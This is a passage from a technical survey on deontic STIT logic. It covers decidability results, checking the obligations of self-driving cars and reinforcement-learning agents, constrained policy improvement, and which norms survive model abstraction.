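This is Horty's definition with "allowed" in place of "undominated", so a designer can label actions directly without inventing values. As in standard deontic logic, however, the model does not rank forbidden actions, and the camera rule needs such a ranking. The model can still express a repair duty at the next stage, because that stage has its own labels.

The language can describe duties that persist and duties that people create. The formula (O*ₐ*[*a*]*interest*) U *repaid* means that a borrower must pay interest until the loan is repaid, where [*a*] is the cstit operator for the borrower. The formula ◇[*patient*] X O*ᵣ*[*r*]*leave* means that the patient can do something now, such as withdrawing consent, that puts the robot *r* under a duty to leave at the next stage. Rong and Ding use formulas like this to express the legal notion of a power. They point out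 that ◇ expresses physical possibility, which isn't quite the same as legal power, since a person may be legally entitled to do something they are physically unable to do.

Rong and Ding's axioms include O*ᵢA* → □O*ᵢA*, where □ means "on every history through this moment". An agent's present duties therefore don't depend on what anyone is choosing at the same moment. Rong and Ding admit that their logic has no account of why some actions are allowed or how norms persist over time, so a modeller has to supply both.

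### Which STIT logics are decidable

A logic is decidable if an algorithm can determine, for any formula, whether some model makes it true. For STIT the answer depends mainly on whether the language can describe what groups of agents do:

| Language | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One agent, no time operators | NP-complete |
| Two or more individual agents, no time operators | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Individual agents with the time operators of CTL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
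| Rong and Ding's logic | Decidable in doubly exponential memory |
| Arbitrary groups, three or more agents | Undecidable |

Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) proved the first two results in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*. NEXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time if it is allowed to guess. Boudou and Lorini (2018) proved the third result in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*. The third problem requires doubly exponential time, as does CTL\* itself, so adding individual agency to CTL\* does not change the complexity class. Rong and Ding call their bound very rough and expect that it can be lowered to the same level. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) instead uses a search for a proof, checking for loops so that the search terminates.

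Groups matter when agents can do something together that none of them can do alone, such as two robots lifting a patient. A group's choice is the intersection of its members' choices. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved that with three or more agents the resulting logic is undecidable. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Arrange the possible outcomes for three agents in a cube, with each agent choosing one coordinate.
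2. "Agents 2 and 3 see to it that *A*" then means that *A* holds all along a line of the cube, because only agent 1's coordinate can still vary.
3. The three pairs of agents therefore give three operators, one for each direction.
4. Logicians already knew that the logic of three such operators, S5³, is undecidable. An algorithm for group STIT would also decide S5³, so there can't be one.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber also showed that no finite list of axioms with the usual rules captures group STIT. Adding time doesn't help, and Boudou and Lorini note that the problem remains undecidable even if no group has more than two members.

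One way to avoid undecidability is to use coalition logic, which combines ◇, the group's agency operator and X into a single operator for "this group can ensure that *A* holds next". However, it describes only what groups can do, not what they actually do. Another option is to put a fixed limit on the number of actions available to each agent. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) translates group STIT with this limit into a logic in which every satisfiable formula has a finite model. The limit matters little for a robot that chooses from a fixed menu of actions. Undecidability is also less of an obstacle for an engineer who already has a finite model of a particular car, because model checking only has to determine whether a given obligation holds in that model.

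## Checking the obligations of self-driving cars and learning agents

Checking whether a system has an obligation is different from checking whether it meets it, because a car that ought to signal before changing lanes has that obligation whether or not it signals. Under the dominance ought, a car has an obligation if every undominated action guarantees the required outcome. This depends on the car's available actions and the values of the histories, not on which action it takes. The car meets the obligation if the action it takes guarantees the outcome.

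Shea-Blymyer and Abbas divide the work between the system designer, who makes sure that the system has the right obligations, and the control engineer, who then builds a controller that meets them. They argue that the designer's part should come first, since nobody benefits from a controller that meets the wrong obligations.

### A model checker for the dominance ought

Engineers usually describe a car by a finite transition system rather than an infinite tree of histories. In their 2021 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas label each transition with an action and a numerical weight, and add a rule that combines the weights along a run into one value. For example, each weight could be the time left before a collision, and a run's value could be its smallest weight, so that the best runs keep the largest safety margin. A discounted sum also works, but plain addition doesn't, because if all the weights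 are positive, every infinite run typically has infinite value and all futures are equally good.

To check whether the car ought to see to it that *A*, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each action available in the starting state, build a version of the system in which the car must take that action first and can do anything afterwards.
2. Compute the lowest and highest value of any run of that version.
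3. Discard an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action. The remaining actions count as undominated.
4. For each remaining action, use an ordinary CTL\* model checker to determine whether *A* holds on every run that starts with it. If it does for all of them, the car has the obligation.

The running time is *O*(2σ(|*T*| + *c* + |*T*|·2ⁿ)), where |*T*| is the number of states and transitions, σ the largest number of transitions out of any state, *c* the running time of step 2 and *n* the length of the formula. Long formulas take much longer to check, as they do in CTL\* model checking generally, but large systems add relatively little time. Conditional obligations take longer because the algorithm has to unroll the system far enough to determine which runs satisfy the condition.

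Step 3 is cruder than Horty's definition, which compares two actions separately for each choice the other agents could make. In the first version of the lane change, Horty's definition rules out every action except signalling. The algorithm instead compares each action's range of values, which is 4 to 4 for staying, 4 to 9 for signalling and 0 to 8 for pushing in. No range lies wholly below another, so the algorithm keeps all three actions. It would report that the car has no duty to signal or to avoid a near miss.

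A "yes" from the algorithm is still reliable, because every action it discards is also dominated under Horty's definition, but a "no" may be wrong. This matters most for weak permissions, because the algorithm can report one that the car doesn't have.

### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the algorithm on a published controller that lets a car merge onto a highway, cruise and exit, or safely abandon the merge. If every car uses this controller, there are no collisions. They modelled one car with this controller among others that may drive recklessly, so a collision is possible from almost every state.

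In some runs of the model the car reaches the highway, in some it reaches the exit within four steps, and in some it never collides. But the car has no obligation to see to it that it never collides, except in the state where it has given up entering. It doesn't even have an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step, because a reckless driver could hit it whatever it does.

More surprisingly, the car has no such obligation even on the condition that no collision ever happens. The condition only limits which histories the algorithm counts when it compares actions; the best action must still guarantee the outcome on all its histories, including those with a reckless driver. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for drivers as a group. This describes traffic fairly, but a regulator would be unlikely to accept that an individual car has no duty to avoid crashing.

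They then changed the model so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and another driver is determined to be aggressive. With a high weight on yielding, the car does have a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. With different weights, refusing to yield becomes undominated too. The car then loses this duty and gains permission to drive aggressively, although its states and actions have not changed.

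Weights can also take away useful permissions. An ambulance, for example, may sometimes need to leave the highway early. The original model permits this, but weights that favour a period of cautious cruising remove the permission.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Mobileye's rule set for self-driving cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it as an alternative to proving safety by test driving. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

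No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since other cars may box it in. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, and that no accidents happen if everyone follows the rules. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes its goal as a set of rules with a mathematical proof that following them prevents collisions.

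Mobileye's paper expresses RSS through equations of motion. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised the rules behind the equations, beginning with "Do not hit someone from behind":

⊙[*car* cstit: ¬*hit*]

If a collision becomes unavoidable, this obligation lapses, because "ought" implies "can". They also consider a version about refraining:

⊙[*car* cstit: ¬[*car* dstit: *hit*]]

Under this weaker obligation, the car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately ensure a collision. The obligation stays in force when a collision is unavoidable, but the car then fulfils it trivially. Neither version is quite right for a long journey. The car can seldom guarantee that it won't hit anyone, so it seldom has the stronger obligation. It can fulfil the weaker one with any action that leaves some chance of avoiding the collision, and this includes some very bad driving.

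Another rule is that right-of-way is given, not taken. An obvious translation of it has an absurd consequence. Let *p* mean that the car proceeds and *g* that all the others give way to it. The translation is that the car ought to see to it that ¬(*p* ∧ ¬*g*), which is equivalent to ¬*p* ∨ *g*. Suppose the car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding. Since ¬*p* is impossible, the car can guarantee ¬*p* ∨ *g* only by guaranteeing *g*. Under this translation, it therefore ought to make all the others give way.

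Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace this translation with a more passive one:

⊙[*car* cstit: G(¬*g* → ¬*p*)]

The car ought to see to it that it never proceeds (*p*) unless it has the right-of-way (*g*). But ¬*g* → ¬*p* is also equivalent to ¬*p* ∨ *g*, so the same absurd duty follows for the sliding car. A refraining version would avoid this, because the sliding car doesn't ensure that the others fail to give way. Traffic would also stop if nobody ever gave way, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty of the whole group to give someone the right-of-way.

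According to RSS, a car that wants to change lanes doesn't have to wait forever for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised this in 2020 as an obligation not to insist on waiting, and in 2021 as a permission. A very cautious car would violate the obligation but couldn't violate the permission.

### A licence to facilitate accidents

Under RSS, a car is responsible only for possible accidents between itself and another car, not for those between two other cars. Yet a driver who keeps braking for no reason can cause the car behind to brake sharply and be hit by a third. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use STIT logic to show what the RSS position implies. Let *crash* be an accident between two other cars that our car could facilitate.

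1. [*car* dstit: *crash*] means that the car facilitates the accident.
2. [*car* dstit: ¬[*car* dstit: *crash*]] means that it refrains from doing so.
3. RSS does not require the car to refrain, so the car may refrain from refraining.
4. Refraining from refraining is equivalent to acting, so the car may facilitate the accident.

They conclude that RSS needs refinement, and the gap they point to is real. But the derivation adds little, because step 3 already contains most of the conclusion. If no rule requires the car to refrain from facilitating the accident, then facilitating it is weakly permitted, which is clear without the equivalence.

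Step 1 is also doubtful. The dstit operator requires the car's action to guarantee the crash, but a car that brakes repeatedly only makes a crash more likely, so the formula describes something worse than facilitating. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also leave out the RSS rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, because they find it too vague to formalise. Read literally, this rule could cover accidents between other cars, which would make step 3 false.

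### When an obligation goes unmet

Suppose that a car ought to see to it that it eventually leaves the highway, and it drives past its exit. As with the visit to the sick relative, the duty may not carry over. For example, suppose that taking the first exit is worth 10, taking the next exit is worth 2, and staying on the highway to the end is worth 5. At the first exit, leaving dominates driving on. Once the car has passed that exit, staying on dominates leaving, so the car no longer has a duty to leave, even though it still could.

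Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also prove two results for an agent that acts optimally. If it ought to ensure that *A* eventually happens, and *A* can't happen yet, then at the next moment it still ought to ensure that *A* eventually happens. If it ought to ensure "*A* now or *B* next", and its action rules out *A* now, then at the next moment it ought to ensure *B*. Neither result applies to the car that missed its exit.

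To find that car's obligations, a designer must therefore run the checker again from the car's current state. If the value of a run is a discounted sum or a long-run average, the result doesn't depend on when the car reached that state, so one check per state is enough.

### Obligations when the probabilities are known

The dominance ought does not depend on how likely each outcome is, so it ruled out none of the three actions in the second version of the lane change. If the other driver makes room with probability 0.6, the expected values are 4 for staying, 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 for signalling and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for pushing in, so the car ought to signal. If pushing in could end in a crash with a value of minus a million, it would be the best action only if the other driver had less than about a one-in-a-million chance of holding speed.

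*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced expected act utilitarianism (EAU), a STIT logic for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In EAU, an agent ought to ensure an outcome exactly when all the actions with the highest expected value guarantee it. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as "with probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually tells a nurse", which the paper expresses in a temporal logic called PCTL. A car that can't guarantee it will avoid collisions can therefore still have a duty to keep their probability low.

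To find the obligations of a learning agent, they translate its Markov decision process (MDP) into a STIT model:

- Each visit to a state becomes a moment, so a state that the agent visits three times becomes three moments.
- Each action in the MDP becomes a set of histories, with the same probabilities for the possible next states.
- The value of a history is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

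The value of an action *K* in the STIT model is then

*Q*(*K*) = Σ Pr(*m′*) (*R*(*m′*) + γ max *Q*(*K′*)),

where the sum is over the moments *m′* that may follow, *R* is the reward, γ the discount factor, and *K′* ranges over the actions available at *m′*. This is the Bellman equation, which standard learning algorithms already use to find the best policy. The best actions in the MDP are therefore also the best in the STIT model, and one can read the agent's obligations off its optimal policy. A half-trained agent already has these obligations, but it may not yet meet them.

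The 2022 checker finds the best first actions and then uses the model checker PRISM to test what they guarantee. It fixes only the first action, so a formula counts as an obligation only if it holds whatever the agent does later. This is so demanding that a robot whose best first step is towards the patient may have no duty to reach her, because it could still turn round. In 2024 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extended the logic to strategies, which also fix the agent's later choices.

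### Forcing a violation

An optimal policy never takes a forbidden step, so to test a contrary-to-duty obligation one has to force the violation and check the agent's obligations from the state where it ends up. An example from the 2022 paper shows how this works. The agent can choose *K*₁ or *K*₂, and *K*₁ leads to a further choice between *K*₃ and *K*₄:

| Choice | Value of the outcome | Expected value |
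|---|---|---|
| *K*₂ | 10 or 5, equally likely | 7.5 |
| *K*₁, then *K*₃ | 7 | 7.0 |
| *K*₁, then *K*₄ | 8 (probability 0.7) or 4 (probability 0.3) | 6.8 |

The agent ought to choose *K*₂. If we force it to choose *K*₁ instead, its best remaining action is *K*₃. It then ought to ensure whatever *K*₃ guarantees, which it had no duty to do before the violation.

An agent can also have obligations that nobody thought to check. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a nurse robot that ought to help a patient, as intended, but also ought sometimes to speed away afterwards. Listing all of an agent's obligations doesn't help, because there can be more than 100,000 even among short formulas, and most are trivial. Their tool therefore uses a designer's ratings to learn which formulas to propose.

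In a pilot study, four computer science students tried the tool on a small grid world with a cliff. They rated its suggestions 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 13 for random obligations. The grid world had no ethical content.

### Improving a policy under a constraint

If an agent's reward doesn't give it the obligations it should have, one solution is to keep the reward and impose the norm as a constraint. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) does this for norms that must hold with a required probability. The reward describes the agent's mission, such as finishing a patient's morning routine quickly, and the constraint rules out some ways of achieving it. Unlike a penalty, the constraint doesn't have to be weighed against the reward.

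Their algorithm adapts policy improvement, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

1. Start with any policy that satisfies the constraint.
2. Pick a state. For each action there, compute the probability of satisfying the norm if the agent takes that action once and then follows the current policy.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is too low.
4. Of the remaining actions, find the one with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if this improves the policy.
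5. Repeat for the other states until a full pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the algorithm stops at a policy that satisfies the constraint and is locally optimal, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would increase the reward. A policy that differs in several states might still achieve a much higher reward.

The proof has a gap, because step 2 tests a single departure from the policy while step 4 makes the change permanent. Suppose the care robot must eventually tell a nurse, with probability at least 0.9. It earns 10 points a minute while it works and 3 a minute once it has told her, and γ is 0.9. Telling her at once is worth 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 points. Working for one more minute and then telling her is worth 10 + 0.9 × 37 = 43.3. This change passes the test in step 2 because the robot still tells her. But a policy assigns one action to each state,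 so after the switch the robot keeps working and never tells her. Recomputing the probability from the starting state before accepting each change would prevent this.

In their experiments, Makarova and Abbas found the true optimum by trying every policy, which is feasible only for very small problems. On a four-state MDP, the algorithm reached the optimum under both constraints they tried. On a six-state robot grid, the constraint was to reach a target with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm satisfied it but stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71.

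Occasional random choices help the algorithm escape from poor local optima. A harder constraint on the same grid required the agent to avoid a hazard until it reached a goal, with probability at least 0.85. At the best rate of random choice, the algorithm found the optimum in 42 of 100 runs. With unlimited time, random choices would lead to the best policy, but Makarova and Abbas admit that this is little better than trying every policy.

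### Do duties come from rewards?

Both the dominance ought and EAU derive obligations from values, so bad values produce bad obligations. If a nurse robot's reward for speed is too high, it has an obligation to speed under the logic, and it meets that obligation by speeding. The checker can therefore show which obligations follow from a reward function, but not whether those obligations are morally right.

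One might answer that the values should represent what is morally best, not what the agent is trained to pursue. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) treats this "deontic utility" as primitive and separate from any agent's preferences. Makarova and Abbas likewise distinguish the reward for the mission from an implicit second reward that underlies the norm. Satisfying the norm means acting optimally according to this second reward.

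It may not be possible to write down the deontic utility, because some requirements in LTL can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state. Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of PCTL. The designer would then have to assign a value to each whole history, and would need a criterion for which histories deserve high values. The obvious criterion is a logical formula that describes good behaviour, but the values were supposed to provide that description. Makarova and Abbas call this a circularity "from 'best' to 'maximal utility' back to 'best'", and note that it seems to make the deontic utility unnecessary.

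Their own algorithm avoids the circularity because it does not use a deontic utility. The designer supplies the formula directly. Neither the algorithm nor the proof relies on STIT logic, so both would be the same if the formula were an ordinary engineering requirement. The 2022 checker can similarly be used to compare the obligations that a reward produces with a list of intended ones, but the comparison is informative only if somebody has drawn up the list independently of the reward.

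## Norms that abstraction preserves and norms that it does not

Model checkers, including those for obligations, work on a simplified model of the car or robot. If the model is an over-approximating abstraction, it includes all the runs of the real system plus some extra ones, so whatever is true of all the model's runs is also true of all the real runs. But the extra runs can make a claim that some run exists, or that one option is better than another, true of the model and false of the real system.

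Clarke and colleagues published the basic theorem in 1994. A formula that is true in the abstract model is also true in the real system if A ("on all runs") is its only path quantifier and every "not" stands directly in front of an atomic statement. The formula can use "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" freely. The theorem is about formulas in general, and its application to each kind of norm is new here, as are the counterexamples given without a source.

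### Bans, deadlines and limits on violations

Abstraction preserves every norm that has an LTL compliance formula, because any LTL formula can be rewritten so that negations apply only to atomic statements, and the path quantifier A in front of the whole formula is implicit.

This covers prohibitions, maintenance duties and duties with a deadline. Deadlines require one step of the model to stand for one step of the robot. If the abstraction merged several minutes into one step, "within ten minutes" would mean different things for the model and the robot.

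Repair duties carry over too, but the formula G(*wrong* → *R*), where *R* means that the robot leaves at once and tells a nurse in time, is also true of a robot that never enters wrongly. To confirm that the repair duty was tested, an engineer might check that the model has at least one run with a wrongful entry. But that run could be one of the extra runs that the abstraction adds, in which case the real robot may never use its repair routine.

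A care home might also tolerate two wrongful entries but not three. The formula for this is

¬F(*wrong* ∧ XF(*wrong* ∧ XF *wrong*)),

and a longer formula of the same shape expresses "at most *k* violations" for any fixed *k*. It is a safety property, because nothing can undo the third entry. It carries over because a real run and its counterpart have their wrongful entries at exactly the same minutes. Limits on total penalties carry over for the same reason, with or without discounting. If no run of the model costs the robot more than 20 points, no real run does.

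Neufeld and colleagues describe shields that use a simplified Markov decision process to estimate how likely each of a learning agent's actions is to lead to a violation. The theorem does not justify these probability estimates. It would justify a shield that blocks every action after which some run of the model contains a violation, but that shield might block nearly every action.

### Duties without a deadline

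The undated duty to tell a nurse, G(*wrong* → F *nurse*), also carries over if one can prove it on the model. It is hard to prove because merging two successive states gives the model a loop, like the one that kept the care robot in the corridor forever.

Splitting the merged state again is one remedy. Another is to assume that the robot doesn't get stuck. *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) gives a typical fairness condition of this kind: if a step is possible infinitely often, the system takes it infinitely often. For the corridor, the assumption could simply be that the robot is outside the corridor infinitely often, and the formula to check becomes

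GF ¬*corridor* → G(*wrong* → F *nurse*).

This is true of every run of the model, including the looping run, which breaks the assumption. So it is also true of the real robot.

Someone still has to show that the real robot satisfies the assumption. If the corridor is 20 metres long and the motors always move the robot towards the nurse at 10 centimetres a second or more, it gets through in at most 200 seconds. But that limit is a deadline, and the care home might as well write it into the norm. If a parked trolley can block the corridor for good, the assumption is false and the real robot can stay in the corridor forever, as it does in the looping run.

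### Keeping the facts that norms depend on

The theorem applies only if the model keeps the facts that the norm mentions. One abstraction that Clarke and colleagues use replaces a number with its count of binary digits. This is fine for checking whether a multiplication overflows, but it is too coarse to state a speed limit of 50 km/h for a car. All speeds from 32 to 63 km/h have six binary digits, so the model would treat 45 and 55 alike.

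One can still cautiously label the merged state "over 50" because it includes some speeds over 50. A proof that the car never enters that state is then valid for the real car, but such a proof exists only if the car never goes faster than 31.

A merged state should be labelled with a fact that triggers a duty if that fact is true in *any* of the real states it combines, and with a fact that fulfils a duty only if that fact is true in *all* of them. If the model labelled this way satisfies "when *c*, do *p*", so does the real system, because any real state where *c* is true belongs to a merged state labelled *c*. That merged state must also be labelled *p*, so *p* is true in the real state.

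Some facts can trigger one norm and end another. "The bathroom is occupied" triggers the ban on entering, and it might also end a duty to keep the hall light on. Such facts need two labels, one for whether they must be true in a state and one for whether they may be. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) describes models with both labels.

Keeping the fact is usually better. In work on counterexample-guided refinement, Clarke and colleagues automatically extract atomic formulas from the program and build the abstraction to preserve the logical relations between them. If "speed over 50" is one of these formulas, the abstraction will separate 45 from 55.

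A strong permission causes no problem for abstraction once it is written as an exception in the condition of a ban. For the care robot, *fall* is then one of the facts the model should keep. If the model has lost it, the safe course is to ignore the exception and try to prove that the robot never enters an occupied bathroom, because a robot that obeys the total ban also obeys the ban with an exception. Assuming a fall wherever one is possible would be a mistake, since it would allow entries that the real rules forbid.

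Compliance with the ban carries over here. Whether the robot can get through the door after a fall is a separate matter that depends on the options it has.

### Weak permissions and lawful options

A weak permission cannot be violated, so there is no compliance formula for abstraction to preserve. The closest claim about runs is that *p* happens on at least one compliant run, but that run may exist only in the abstract model.

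(If a theorem prover instead applies the rulebook to the facts in a state, and the model keeps those facts, then the prover reaches the same result for the model and the robot. But that shows only that no rule forbids *p*. It doesn't show that the robot can do *p* and stay within the other rules.)

The claim that a lawful option always exists has the same weakness, and it matters more, because this is how a designer would rule out dilemmas. Suppose the robot is outside the occupied bathroom at minute nine and hasn't yet reminded the patient about her medicine. If the intercom works, it can remind her from there. If the intercom is broken, it must either enter or miss the deadline. Now let the abstraction drop the state of the intercom. The two situations become one state, *door*, with three possible next steps:

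- *door* → reminded from outside
- *door* → entered
- *door* → deadline missed

The first step is lawful, so the robot always has a lawful option in the model. But when the intercom is broken, the real robot has no lawful option, and the designer never finds out.

*Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* includes a longer-range version, AG EF *reset*, which means that from every state on every run, some continuation reaches a reset state. "The robot can always return to a state where it violates no norms" has this form. Abstraction preserves the universal quantifier A but not the existential quantifier E.

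One solution is to prove a stronger property. For deadlock, Clarke and colleagues recommend showing that the system makes progress on every run, rather than that it could always take a step. Similarly, AG EF *out* can be replaced by AG AF *out*, "the robot always does get out of the bathroom", which abstraction preserves and which implies the original formula. This doesn't help when the robot has an option that it rightly doesn't use.

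### Guaranteed transitions

Larsen and Thomsen introduced the more general repair in *A modal process logic*, which uses models with two kinds of transition. Some transitions are required, so any finished version of the system must have them, and others are only allowed. Larsen and Thomsen intended the models for specifying systems still under design. In an example from Antonik and colleagues, a measuring device must poll its sensor and report the value when it gets a request, and may also keep a log.

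The terms "required" and "allowed" do not express norms here, since a required transition could be a wrongful entry. "Guaranteed" and "possible" are less confusing names, at least when the model is an abstraction of an existing robot.

Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan, in *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, use these models for abstraction. Let *a* and *b* be abstract states, each standing for a set of real ones:

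- The step from *a* to *b* is possible if *some* real state in *a* can step to a state in *b*.
- It is guaranteed if *every* real state in *a* can step to a state in *b*.

In the corridor example, the merged state C has possible steps to the nurse and to itself. Neither is guaranteed, because the near end of the corridor doesn't lead directly to the nurse and the far end leads only to her. The false claim that the robot can reach the nurse within two minutes therefore no longer passes.

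To prove a formula, the checker evaluates "on all runs" over the possible steps and "on some run" over the guaranteed ones. Godefroid and colleagues state the result for the modal mu-calculus, a very expressive logic in which the two can alternate freely: whatever the checker proves about the model is true of the program, and whatever it refutes is false. For AG EF *out*, the argument goes like this:

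1. Take any real state *s* that the robot can reach. The abstract state *a*₀ that contains it can be reached by possible steps.
2. Since the model passed the check, a path of guaranteed steps *a*₀ → *a*₁ → … → *a*ₙ leads to a state labelled *out*.
3. The first step is guaranteed, so *s* has a successor in *a*₁. That successor has one in *a*₂, and so on until the robot is out.

There is now a third verdict, "unknown", which applies to the robot at the door because the step from *door* to "reminded from outside" is possible but not guaranteed. Splitting *door* by the state of the intercom removes this uncertainty. The lawful step is guaranteed if the intercom works and impossible if it is broken. If a guaranteed path leads to the state with the broken intercom, the dilemma is real.

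Godefroid and colleagues show that finding the guaranteed steps takes no more computation than finding the possible ones, and that two ordinary model-checking runs are enough to get the three-way verdict.

The method can still be too cautious. Suppose that the bathroom has two doors, one of which is always jammed, and the model doesn't record which. The robot can always get out, but no step to a particular corridor is guaranteed. Godefroid and colleagues meet the same problem in a program that copies one number into another, when the model records only whether the second number is odd. The copy must be odd or even, but neither result is guaranteed. They solve this by allowing a guaranteed step to a *set* of abstract states, here "one corridor or the other". With *n* recorded facts, the number of states can then rise from 2ⁿ to 2^(2ⁿ), so four facts can give up to 65,536 states instead of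 16.

Bisimulation is a stricter remedy that requires related states to agree on the atomic statements and each to match every step of the other. The model therefore has no extra options, and every CTL\* formula has the same truth value in both. Clarke and colleagues proved a similar two-way result for what they call exact approximations, but in their experience these allow very little simplification. Antonik, Huth and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Decision Problems for Mixed and Modal Specifications*, object that the ordinary one-way relation is too weak because it "only limits faulty behaviours, without enforcing any correct ones". Guaranteed transitions let the modeller choose a requirement stricter than the one-way relation but looser than bisimulation.

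### What the agent sees to

Claims about agency depend on which outcomes belong to which action. Suppose that the abstraction must keep the agent's actions as they are and may only add outcomes to them. The model then cannot treat "use the intercom" as an action that exists only when the intercom works, because the *door* state would include an action that the robot sometimes lacks. The model instead needs an action such as "try the intercom", with failure among its outcomes.

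Under this condition, the cstit operator is safe for any LTL formula *A* without agency operators, meaning that if an action guarantees *A* in the model, the real action guarantees *A* too. This holds because *A* is true on all of the action's histories in the model, and every real history of the action has a counterpart among them with the same atomic statements.

"The robot *can* see to it that *A*" also holds in reality if it holds in the model, because an action that guarantees *A* in the model is available in reality. This claim is therefore more robust than "*A* happens on some run". Antonik and colleagues point out that refinement with guaranteed transitions closely resembles alternating simulation, a relation from game theory that likewise separates what a system controls from what it doesn't.

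The dstit operator is less reliable, because it also requires *A* to be avoidable. Suppose the bathroom door has an alarm that alerts a nurse to every wrongful entry, whatever the robot does. The abstraction omits the alarm's power supply, which adds a history in which the alarm has no power and nobody alerts the nurse. In the model, a robot that reports its own wrongful entry therefore deliberately sees to it that the nurse knows. In reality she would have known anyway, so the dstit claim is false.

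Norms with nested agency operators are a worse problem for abstraction. In the refraining version of the rule against hitting the car in front, the car must see to it that it does not deliberately ensure a collision. Suppose that accelerating makes a collision certain, but the abstraction adds a history on which the other car turns down a side road. Accelerating no longer guarantees a collision in the model, so the modelled car counts as refraining from one even though the real car ensures it.

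### How extra outcomes create and destroy duties

The dominance ought depends on which actions are undominated and on what they guarantee, and extra outcomes can change both. Two cases with a single agent and two actions are enough to show that duties can disappear and appear:

| | Action | Real outcome | Outcome added by the abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | Value 2, with *A* | Value 0, without *A* |
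| Case 1 | 2 | Value 1, without *A* | None |
| Case 2 | 1 | Value 2, with *A* | Value 3, with *A* |
| Case 2 | 2 | Value 2, without *A* | None |

In case 1, action 1 actually dominates action 2, so the agent ought to ensure *A*. In the abstract model, action 1 may lead to 2 or to 0. The agent then has no duty to ensure *A*, because neither action dominates the other and action 1 no longer guarantees *A* anyway.

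In case 2, the real actions are equally good and action 2 doesn't lead to *A*, so the agent has no duty to ensure *A*. In the model, action 1 is never worse than action 2 and may be better, so it dominates and the agent has a duty to ensure *A*.

A designer who wants to confirm that a car has some duty would only waste time on case 1 but would be misled by case 2. The reverse is true for someone checking a weak permission, which is the absence of a duty.

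An abstraction can lose an obligation without inventing any outcomes. Suppose that on a dry road signalling is worth 10 to a car and staying in lane is worth 9, and that on a wet road they are worth 5 and 4. The car ought to signal on either road. If the model merges the two roads, signalling leads to 10 or 5 and staying in lane leads to 9 or 4, all of which are real outcomes. But signalling no longer dominates, because it can lead to 5 while staying in lane can lead to 9.

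*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* covers a related case, in which an agent can't tell which of several moments it is in. The paper's "subjective" ought compares the actions separately at each of those moments, so a car that can't see whether the road is wet would still have the duty to signal. A designer could compare actions this way too, but only by keeping the wet and dry roads distinct, which gives up the simplification.

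The checker that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built happens to avoid half of the problem. Because it discards an action only if the action's whole range of values lies below another's, it can't be fooled in the manner of case 2:

1. Extra outcomes can only widen an action's range of values.
2. So if the checker discards an action in the model, it would also discard it in the real system.
3. Every action that is really undominated therefore stays in the comparison.
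4. If all the remaining actions guarantee *A* in the model, all the undominated ones guarantee it in reality, and the agent really has the duty.

In case 2 the ranges are 2 to 3 and 2 to 2. The checker keeps both actions and correctly reports no duty. In case 1 it misses the duty, so a report of no duty is still unreliable. The argument also requires both systems to have the same actions and each real history to have the same value as its counterpart.

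Another repair is to leave values out of the model. van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, mark some of an agent's choices as ideal and say that the agent ought to see to whatever is true throughout them. If the abstraction marks a choice as ideal whenever it is ideal in any of the merged states, every obligation in the abstract model also holds in the full system, because the model's ideal choices include all the histories of the system's ideal choices. This requires knowing which choices in the full system are ideal. A rulebook may determine that, but if it takes a calculation of dominance on the full system, the abstraction saves no work.

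### Few violations and as few as possible

Abstraction preserves the norm "at most one violation", as shown above. It does not preserve "as few violations as possible", because that norm, like the dominance ought, compares what the agent does with what it could have done.

Suppose that the care robot has two routes, and that the better route is the one with the smaller number of violations in the worst case. The robot takes route 1:

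| | Route 1, really | Route 2, really | Extra run in the model | Best route, really | Best route in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | 1 | 0 | 2 violations on route 2 | 2 | 1 |
| False alarm | 1 | 2 | 3 violations on route 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the robot passes the test only because the extra run makes the alternative look bad. With a fixed limit, extra runs may make a robot that keeps to the limit fail the test, but they never make one that exceeds it pass.

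This also limits what one can conclude from training. Ordered restraining bolts guarantee that an optimal merchant breaks its most important norm as rarely as possible, but only in the grid world where it learned. If that grid world were a simplified model of a real market, the guarantee would not extend to the market, even if every real run had a counterpart in the model.

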